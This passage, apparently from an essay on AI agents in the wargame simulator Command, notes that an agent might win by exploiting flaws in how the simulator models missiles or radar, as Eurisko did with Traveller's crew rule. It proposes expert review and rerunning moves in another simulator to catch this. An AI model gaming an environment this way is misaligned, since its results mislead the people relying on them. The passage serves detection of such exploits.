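Even a clear win would measure only how well the agent plays the game. If it wins by exploiting a flaw in how *Command* models missiles or radar, as Eurisko did with *Traveller*'s crew rule, players will learn little about a real enemy, though developers will have a flaw to fix. Experts could check for such exploits by reviewing recordings of the games and running the decisive moves in a different simulator.
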